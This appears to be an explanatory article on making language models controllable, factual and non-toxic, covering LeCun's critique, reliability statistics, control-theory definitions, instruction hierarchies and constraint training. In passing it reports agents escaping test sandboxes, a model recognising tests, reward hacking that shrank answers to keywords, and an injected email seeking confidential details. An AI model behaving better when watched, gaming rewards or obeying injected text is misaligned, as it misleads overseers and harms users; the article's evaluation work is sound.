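# Making large language models controllable, factual and non-toxic: the methods, their limits, and the case for new ones

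## How language models write, and the claim that they cannot be fixed

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, half an email or some lines of code, it writes what could plausibly come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use LLMs to write their responses. People who build on these models usually want controllability, factuality and non-toxicity. Controllability means that the model produces the output requested by those entitled to instruct it. Factuality means that its statements are true, or that a given source supports them. Non-toxicity means that the text contains nothing abusive, hateful or demeaning, as judged by people or by a classifier trained on people's judgments. No model in use meets any of these three goals every time.

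Yann LeCun has argued since early 2023 that this will not change as long as models write the way they do now. LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He led Meta's AI research for twelve years, then left to build a different kind of system at a new company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1bn from investors (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026). His argument starts from how a model produces a sentence.

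### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

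Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top-scoring tokens. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

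LeCun describes the same loop in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The process is "autoregressive" because each output becomes part of the next input, and he thinks the models' name should include the word. He explains that the method works for text because the dictionary is finite, so a computer can assign a probability to every entry. He says nobody knows how to do that properly for every possible next frame of a video.

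Only the text passes from one step to the next. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, gives the example of a model writing the fragment "ana" and then a space. The same function runs twice, and no separate store of concepts or intentions survives in between. Real systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute all of them from the text. If the model has anything like a plan for the rest of the sentence, it has to form that plan again within each step.

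LeCun goes further and says that the models produce one token after another without planning the answer. This is a separate claim, about the computation that produces the tokens rather than the order in which they are written. Fridman made roughly this objection in the interview, saying that one token at a time might be all a model needs if its internal picture of the world were good enough. LeCun replied that this assumes the models have such a picture.

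An example shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose an operator has told the model to answer in one English word, and a user asks for the capital of Australia. The table compares the right first token with three wrong ones and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The scores are illustrative, and the formula converts them to probabilities.

| First token | What it begins | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
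|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | the right answer | 8 | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| Sydney | a false answer | 5 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| The | a full sentence, against the instruction | 4 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Idiot | an insult | 0 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

If a million people asked at the higher temperature, about 47,000 would get the wrong city, 17,000 an unwanted sentence, and 300 an insult. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so the softmax by itself never gives a token zero probability. Operators can exclude unlikely tokens by sampling only from the few most likely ones, or by always taking the top one. Either method would remove the insult here, but wouldn't help if training had left "Sydney" with the highest score. Always taking the top token would then give the wrong city every time.

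### Where the scores come from

Most of what a model has learned comes from pretraining. Developers collect a large body of text and adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) puts the training text at about $10^{13}$ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

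In pretraining, a model learns to predict whatever people wrote. Some people wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, some answered forum questions with insults, and many answered in full sentences. This is why each of the three wrong tokens appears in the table. LeCun makes the same point about behavior in general in his slides, where he writes that the models "mimic behaviors from the training set".

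Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward directly. In the example, post-training would raise the score of "Canberra" and lower the scores of the other three.

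Further training after pretraining works, though unevenly. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records a 2023 conversation between LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. Ng called the step from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, to the versions behind ChatGPT "real progress". He thought the newer models were much less toxic but still made things up.

Post-training, the techniques applied after a model's initial training, accounts for a growing share of recent gains, according to the second International AI Safety Report. The passage is reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). The report's definition of post-training is broader than most engineers' and includes letting a model use more computing on a problem. In practice, that often means the model writes out long working before it answers, still one token at a time.

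The operator's instruction in the example would normally sit in a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's message to set the assistant's job, tone and limits. Unlike a configuration file, the system prompt is processed by the model as more tokens, with markers to show where it begins and ends. The model follows it to the extent that post-training has taught it to give such text priority, so an instruction to use one word makes "The" less likely but still possible.

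### What LeCun said, and when

On 13 February 2023, LeCun posted a list on LinkedIn of what he called his unwavering opinion of current LLMs. He wrote that they were useful as writing aids but made things up, and that human feedback could mitigate this but not fix it. He predicted that there "*will* be better systems that are factual, non toxic, and controllable", which would be based on different principles and would not be autoregressive.

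He published the argument behind the prediction the next month. After speaking on 24 March in New York University's public debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he posted his slides on Twitter with a short thread. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), has a copy. He argued that every token carries some chance of leaving the set of correct answers, and that these chances compound over a long answer. Training and RLHF can reduce the chance per token, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He wrote that a solution would have to make LLMs non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

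The best-known wording of the claim comes from a slide that Yann LeCun has shown for years. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes on a talk he gave that May, already includes the line that autoregressive LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic". The full text is in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), his slides for a remote keynote on 21 July 2023 at MIT's workshop *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023). LeCun writes there that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", and that they "are not controllable". The slide ends, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

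The Harvard lecture of 28 March 2024 had the same slide, word for word. He showed it again at New York University on 10 September 2025, with the words "assuming independence of errors" added to the calculation, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. That is a large assumption, and he still ended the slide by calling the problem unfixable.

The slide makes a stronger claim than the March 2023 thread. The thread claims that training can reduce the error rate but never bring it to zero, while the slide claims that language models cannot be made factual at all. A company that can accept one false answer in ten thousand has no reason to worry if the thread is right, but would have to give up if the slide, read literally, were true. LeCun's argument better supports the thread's version, because the fact that small errors compound does not limit how small they can be made.

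His emphasis has also shifted. In April 2026 he complained that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and called it a mistake to expect human-level intelligence from LLMs, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. In Paris that September, he said LLMs are not a viable path to intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He may be right, but that is a separate matter, because a model could fall far short of human intelligence and still answer a bank's customers accurately and politely.

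He still makes the older promise, though. In a Paris talk in February 2025, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", rather than through fine-tuning, as LLMs are. The AMI Labs website also lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of what the company is building.

### Three claims in one position

There are three independent claims here: that controllability, factuality and non-toxicity are distinct problems, that they are engineering problems, and that solving them takes new methods.

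LeCun never quite says that the problems are distinct. The slide groups factuality and toxicity with an "etc." and attributes both to one cause, a token that strays from the correct answers. It gives no separate argument for "not controllable". On that account, the problems are symptoms of a single one. But his proposed replacement suggests that they are distinct, because it has separate cost modules for factuality, toxicity and style, which would have little purpose if satisfying one satisfied the rest.

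An output can meet one of the requirements and fail another. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia in one word, "Sydney" is polite and follows the instruction but is false. "The capital is Canberra" is true and polite but ignores the instruction, and "Canberra, idiot" is true but abusive. Ng's remark that toxicity had fallen a good deal while the models went on making things up suggests that the problems also respond differently to the same training. But this was one practitioner's impression, and the problems may still share a cause inside the model.

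LeCun is much more explicit that alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, is an engineering problem. In his 2023 deck, his answer to how to solve it is "Through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". He told Ng that AI is like early cars, which had poor brakes and no seat belts until people gradually improved them. He has kept to this view. When AI agents went rogue in 2026, he blamed leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that failed to contain the software inside them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

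Two of his own comparisons fit this badly. He likens designing objectives for AI to making laws, but people break laws and argue about what they mean, and no sandbox test will settle whose idea of "abusive" a model should follow. He also told Ng that nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist yet. He was talking about human-level AI, but the remark suggests that much of the engineering he has in mind is for future machines, so it offers little help to someone who has to ship a product on today's models.

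LeCun's most frequent and most forceful claim is that new methods are needed, but it is hard to tell how new they have to be. The slide makes an exception for "a major redesign", and his replacement in the same deck still ends with an autoregressive model that turns a planned answer into words. So he accepts token-by-token output in some form, and seems to object to output that no earlier stage has planned or checked against an objective.

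But many current products already go some way in that direction. The model drafts at length and looks things up, and a verifier (a program or second model) checks its answer. LeCun may have been right if that counts as a major redesign, and the redesign is then well under way. But if only a different architecture counts, the progress of ordinary LLMs is evidence against him.

LLMs have improved a lot. The 2023 and 2024 decks both list mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for, but by February 2026 the International AI Safety Report was recording gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. LeCun's LinkedIn post explains LLMs' success in a related area, computer code, by arguing that the world a program manipulates is limited, deterministic and fully observable, unlike the real world. The same is arguably true of mathematics.

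The reported change is more modest for factual questions about the real world. Hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact, "have become less common", according to AAP's release for the same report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The release also calls current risk management techniques fallible. This modest improvement fits poorly with the slide, but it is roughly what the March 2023 thread would lead one to expect.

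## What would count as success: averages, consistency and guarantees

Whether a reduction in hallucinations is enough depends on what the product has to do. Some buyers need a low average failure rate, such as no more than one failure in a hundred answers across everything users send. Others need consistency, meaning that the model succeeds at a task every time the task is repeated. The most demanding need a guarantee, which is a stated bound on how often the model violates a requirement, together with the assumptions under which the bound holds. Each of these standards can apply to following instructions, factual accuracy or avoiding abusive output. A model with an excellent average may still be inconsistent and come with no guarantee.

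LeCun doesn't specify on his slide which of these standards he means. A good average is enough when someone checks the output before it takes effect and mistakes are easy to fix. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, contrast coding assistants, whose work a person reviews, with customer-service chatbots, whose answer is the final action. They write that if an agent (a model that acts through software tools) completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest, it may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs on its own.

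Averages also count a formatting slip and a deleted database as one failure each, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time would score well. They point to older industries that set explicit targets for the worst outcomes. SIL 4, an industrial safety standard, requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such targets are unnecessary for a chatbot that recommends films but arguably useful for one that gives out drug doses or moves money without approval.

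The number of users matters too, because expected failures grow in proportion to the number of queries (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). People can tolerate a hundred clumsy sentences a day, but perhaps not a hundred insults. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the same tests, GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma almost never did but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, so which model looks worse depends partly on whether gibberish counts.

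### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Engineers measure consistency by running the same task several times. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$ and eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. Pass@8 is the right measure when something can pick out a good attempt, as unit tests can for a computer program. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which nobody can discard the bad attempts.

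Two models with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. For example, model A might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (the average) | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 99.999999% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Most builders should prefer model B, because they can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person, whereas model A could fail on any task.

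Real models fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts the original τ-bench results, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2%.

The gap remains in newer models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A program checked the company's simulated records after each run and failed the run if any change was wrong, missing or extra. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, in 51.70%, a difference of about 15 points. Qwen completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% on all 20 runs. Opus 5 completed 47.53% on all 20, more than four times as many as Qwen. This second comparison is more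 relevant to a buyer who needs refunds done properly every time.

Training can narrow the gap. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on these tasks. Its average in the banking scenario rose from 48% to 62%, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 tries, averaged over all the scenarios, barely changed. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which may be more useful for a product than the ability to solve new ones.

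Nobody knows $p$, so testers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, this gives 8,568 / 15,504, or 55%. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59%, but Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut overestimates on average. They also warn against reading too much into a perfect score. A model that has succeeded in all 20 runs of a task could still fail at it about one time in seven.

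Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model consistent. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting for every model that allowed it and ran each task five times, but outcomes still varied. They attributed this to effects such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although the same models coped well with broken tools. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only a little. That finding rests on two benchmarks with 191 tasks in total and covers no models from the fall of 2026, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems.

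### Humanity's First Exam

The tasks in those tests are fairly long, so a model has many chances to go wrong. Google DeepMind tried much easier tasks in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from leading providers 544 short prompts that most people would find trivial. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

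The researchers collected elementary mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit, identified the narrow skills involved, and wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to miss. At least one of five models released earlier in the year also had to have answered it wrongly at least once in four runs. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, each family built from one seed, and covers 20 skills. Most of the skills involve reasoning or perception, but 52 of the prompts test whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against its usual way of answering.

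The exam has three main scores. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single run. Family pass@4 gives credit if the model answers correctly at least once, and family pass^4 gives credit only if it answers correctly every time, across repeated runs and related versions of the question. The difference between the two family scores is called the "Family Reliability Gap".

The best five models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Even the best model failed at least once in about ten of the 136 families. The weakest model passed nearly all the families at least once, but only 18.6% of them every time. Across the 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

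Taken at face value, the results mean that the models almost always have the ability but sometimes fail to use it. This is probably right for the leading models, though a single correct answer to a question about four mugs can also be a lucky guess.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer before answering helped considerably with text and symbols but far less with pictures. This is probably because written reasoning can catch a slip in arithmetic, but a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts. The finding is somewhat reassuring for builders of text-only products, but a bigger reasoning budget is unlikely to fix misreadings in products that read forms or meters.

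The exam doesn't measure how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because its makers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. It also leaves out abusive text, which has its own tests, as do instruction following and factuality. But its scoring rule can be used in other tests. For example, a developer could write four versions of a customer's complaint, run each several times, and count all four as passed only if every reply was polite.

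### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model gets through a test with no failures at all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If the model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

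$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three". Medical researchers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public collections of harmful prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. The table gives the bound that a clean result supports, and the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce one.

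| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 (the largest collection) | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | practically none |

These collections are good enough to show that a model fails less than once in a hundred prompts. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000, roughly the SIL 4 figure, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At a minute per answer, checking them by hand would take 5,000 hours. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 474,000 trials. Demonstrating the aviation target the same way would take three billion flight hours. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials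 it takes to demonstrate very small failure probabilities.

The formula requires independent trials, so a tester can't save effort by running fewer prompts many times each. Running one prompt repeatedly reveals little about how the model handles others. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of question, which makes up one in 2,000 of those that users ask. A tester who draws 1,000 questions at random and runs each 300 times will collect 300,000 answers, but there is a 61% chance that none of the questions will be of that kind. The results would then seem to show a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, when the true rate is 50 times that.

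Published results of zero often have this weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero or near-zero results in developers' reports and found the counts hard to compare. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the 3/n formula, and the formula can't be applied at all to a 0% reported without a denominator.

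A test also has to detect the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before believing that it found none. The same question applies to language models, because at this scale the grader is usually another model. If the grader catches 80% of failures, 300,000 trials without a flagged failure support an upper bound of 1.25 failures in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's true failure rate is below a chosen threshold while allowing for the grader's errors. Graders that aren't models also make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

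### When users' prompts differ from the test

Even 300,000 flawless, independent, correctly graded trials support a claim only about prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Milletarì and Kundu point out that further attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Suppose a bank's assistant gives a wrong answer to one in a hundred questions about a new type of account and is right about everything else. If such questions make up 0.1% of the test, its measured failure rate is one in 100,000. If the account becomes popular and these questions grow to 10% of what customers ask, the failure rate rises to one in 1,000, although the model has not changed.

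Builders can reduce this problem by continuously testing on a random sample of real conversations after launch. The sample represents actual use, at least by recent customers and with the current version of the model.

The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the model before it, in a November 2026 safety document that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model behaves better during testing than in normal use, the measured failure rate is too low, even when the test prompts are exactly those that users send.

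Adversaries are harder still, because they search for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random. A strange string of characters that makes a model abusive every time might turn up in one of a billion ordinary conversations, so it would add almost nothing to the average failure rate and no realistic test would include it. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online. Attackers can also retry, which makes pass@k the relevant measure for them. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed.

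A bound that holds against people like this has to cover the worst prompt anyone could write. No amount of sampling can establish such a bound, so it has to follow from how the system works. For example, a bank could let its assistant choose only among 50 replies that staff have written and approved. No prompt could then make it insult a customer, provided that none of the replies is insulting and the program enforcing the list has no bugs. The guarantee would not cover accuracy, because the assistant could still pick the wrong reply.

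## Making a model do what it is told

An assistant that can only pick from 50 approved replies is easy to control, but most products need a model that writes new text. The operator then has to find an input that produces the right output, and such an input may not exist. Control engineers face the same problem with aircraft and chemical plants. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies definitions from control engineering to language models.

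### A definition from control theory

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a process. It has a starting state $x_0$ (the text so far), a set $\mathcal{U}$ of inputs that the operator or user can choose, and a measured output $y$, such as the answer's length or a formality score between 0 and 1. The reachable set contains every value of $y$ that some series of inputs can produce after $t$ turns:

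$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{\,y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U} \text{ gives } y_t=y\,\}$$

A model is controllable on a range of outputs if it can reach the whole range from every starting state. A less strict notion is the α-controllable set, which contains the outputs that the model can reach from at least a share 1 − α of the starting states. Suppose a conversation can start in four ways and the user asks for a sentence of 1 to 10 words. If the model can reach lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four starts, those lengths make up the controllable set at α = 25%.

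Nobody can try every input, so the researchers sample. They divide the outputs into $N$ bins, draw $m$ random inputs from one starting state, and record which bins the answers land in. A bin that a random input hits with probability $p$ stays empty with probability $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing any bin that likely or likelier is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below a chosen risk $\delta$ gives their first bound:

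$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

They then repeat the exercise from $k$ random starting states and keep only the bins that the model reached from all of them. A second bound, $k \ge \ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)/\ln(1-\alpha)$, limits how much the result overstates the controllable set, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated overstatement and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding it. For sentence lengths from 1 to 10, with p = 1%, α = 10%, ε = 5% and 95% overall confidence, 64 starting states with 1,008 inputs each are enough. That is about 64,500 conversations, which is practical if a program does the measuring.

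The bounds require no knowledge of how the model works, but they hold only for the inputs, starting states and measuring tool the tester chose. For example, even if no sampled prompt produced a very informal story, a better prompt might.

In the main experiment, three small models had to write text of a given formality. After each attempt, each model received the requested formality and the formality of its text. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models also tended to overshoot when corrected. Larger models did better, but even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

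Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are rarely fully controllable, even on simple tasks. They tested language models far smaller than the leading ones, which would probably do better. The more useful finding may be that a model's controllability varies with the requirement. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length but poor at hitting a requested formality, so success on one requirement is weak evidence of success on another.

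The definition leaves out two things that matter to someone building a product. First, a model may not give a reachable output when someone asks for it, so the researchers also measured the distance between request and result. Second, the definition ignores who supplies the input. A bank wants broad control over its assistant while limiting the outputs anyone else can get from it. But if a customer can find a prompt that makes the assistant insult people, the insult belongs to the reachable set, and the model counts as more controllable.

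### Who may give instructions

A model receives the operator's system prompt, the user's messages, and any documents or search results as one stream of tokens, so it needs a rule for which of these sources can give it instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system's designer trusts the source. Most current schemes rank the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs.

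*IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, turns the ranking into a procedure. The procedure starts with all the responses that satisfy the highest-ranking instruction. It then goes down the ranks, each time keeping only the responses that also satisfy the next instruction, and skips any instruction that conflicts with those above it. Suppose a bank has told its assistant never to discuss other banks' products, and a customer asks it to compare two banks' savings accounts and to answer in French. The assistant should decline to make the comparison, but it should still reply in French.

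An instruction hierarchy often needs more than three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five: the platform's own rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. A model can get the order right for some pairs of levels and wrong for others, so each of the ten pairs needs its own test.

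Operators also need to distinguish rules from defaults. "Answer in English" might be a legal requirement or a guess about who the customers are, and under a strict hierarchy the model must obey it either way. Operators can avoid this by writing the exception into the instruction, as in "Answer in English unless the customer writes in another language."

Ranking by source is hard because the same text can be information in one conversation and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that fetches an email and whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization. Depending on the context, the same email can be plain data or a request for those details, so a filter that checks only the email cannot distinguish the two cases.

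An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict, but it does not address actions that nobody requested, such as those of the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026.

### Checkable and judged constraints

The next step is to turn the instructions into testable constraints. A program can check whether a reply has fewer than 80 words or is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but checking whether it sounds apologetic requires a judge, usually another model.

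Raw agreement rates overstate how consistently models grade answers. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same answers against lists of requirements such as tone and audience. Any two graders gave the same verdict on 94–96% of items, but about 90% of items passed whichever model graded them, so much of this agreement would have happened by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the grader moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of models. A score from a model grader is therefore good enough for choosing between two models, but a poor way to show that 95% of replies meet a standard.

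A model grader can also be much too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier test with ten format instructions per prompt, in which a model grader passed 66% of answers and a program passed 21%.

A program that checks answers can also pass ones that follow an instruction only in form. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used 36 types of constraint, all checked by program. One required blocks of code, and in 82% of the answers that passed, the blocks were empty.

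Replacing a judged constraint with a checkable one makes sense when a fair substitute exists, such as "at most 80 words" for "keep it short". For an apologetic tone, a noisy judge is better than requiring the word "sorry", because a curt refusal can contain that word too.

### Prompting

The simplest method is to write the instruction into the prompt. The added tokens change the probabilities of everything that follows, as the one-word instruction did in the capital of Australia example. Prompting takes minutes, requires no training, and is usually the right method to try first.

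It is hard to predict which wording will work. In the formality experiment, five examples helped two of the models more than five rounds of feedback did, while the third gained more from the feedback. The order of instructions in a list may matter too. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank Capital One, found that Llama and Qwen models favored instructions near the top of a list, whereas Claude and Gemini models favored later ones. But when Vasileva shuffled the order, position had almost no effect across 15 mostly newer models. Moving an important rule to the top is harmless but may not help.

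Rewriting a long list of instructions helps some models follow it. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions by type, merge those that overlapped, and add a note on which should win in a conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, the share followed rose by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reliable change for Sonnet itself. Just reordering the list did little for the two weaker models. The rewrite takes one call and the operator can reuse it for every customer, so it is worth trying with a small, cheap model.

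Letting the model reason before it answers helps more. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 27B satisfied every checkable constraint on 37.6% of tasks with reasoning, up from 22.3% without it, although Qwen3.5 models wrote about eight times as much text when reasoning. Vasileva tried just telling three models to plan first, which had no consistent effect. A larger output limit did help one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit seems to come from having room to work things out rather than from being told to plan.

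### Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints

If a program can check a constraint, developers can also train a model to follow it. The training software samples several answers to a prompt, scores each with the checker, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. No person has to grade the answers, so developers can train on thousands of prompts. Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself, so the improvement remains when the prompt changes.

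The model learns whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the developers wanted. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public dataset whose checkers test an answer's wording and format but not whether it addresses the request. The model's score on IFBench, a test with similar constraints, rose from 27% to 43%. Meanwhile, its median answer to a separate set of prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with further training. Some answers were little more than the required keywords. Because the reward had reached its maximum, anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded.

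Goldstein and colleagues built a replacement, LIFT-Train, in which most of the reward depends on covering the requested content, as judged by another model. Answers did not shrink in the same way. The trained model's score on their own benchmark almost doubled, from 42% to 82%, but it gained less than one percentage point on each of two outside benchmarks that also use judges. IFTrain had slightly lowered scores on both. Rewarding content seems to prevent the worst shortcuts, but these results offer little evidence that it teaches a model to follow instructions in general.

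### Training on an instruction hierarchy

The same technique can teach a model to prioritize instructions according to who gave them. Each task in *IH-Challenge* starts with a high-ranking instruction and a program that can check whether the model followed it, regardless of what the other messages contain. An attacking model then writes lower-ranking messages that conflict with the instruction, and the model being trained must still follow it.

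*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses conflicts between whole tasks, such as a tool result that contains a question the model should not answer. The training raised the rate at which models resisted lower-ranking instructions by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. The gains extended to retrieved documents, tool calls and other languages, although the training examples were short English texts in system and user messages. With this training, a model may learn to ignore lower-ranking text in general, including reasonable requests, so developers should also test it on prompts without conflicts.

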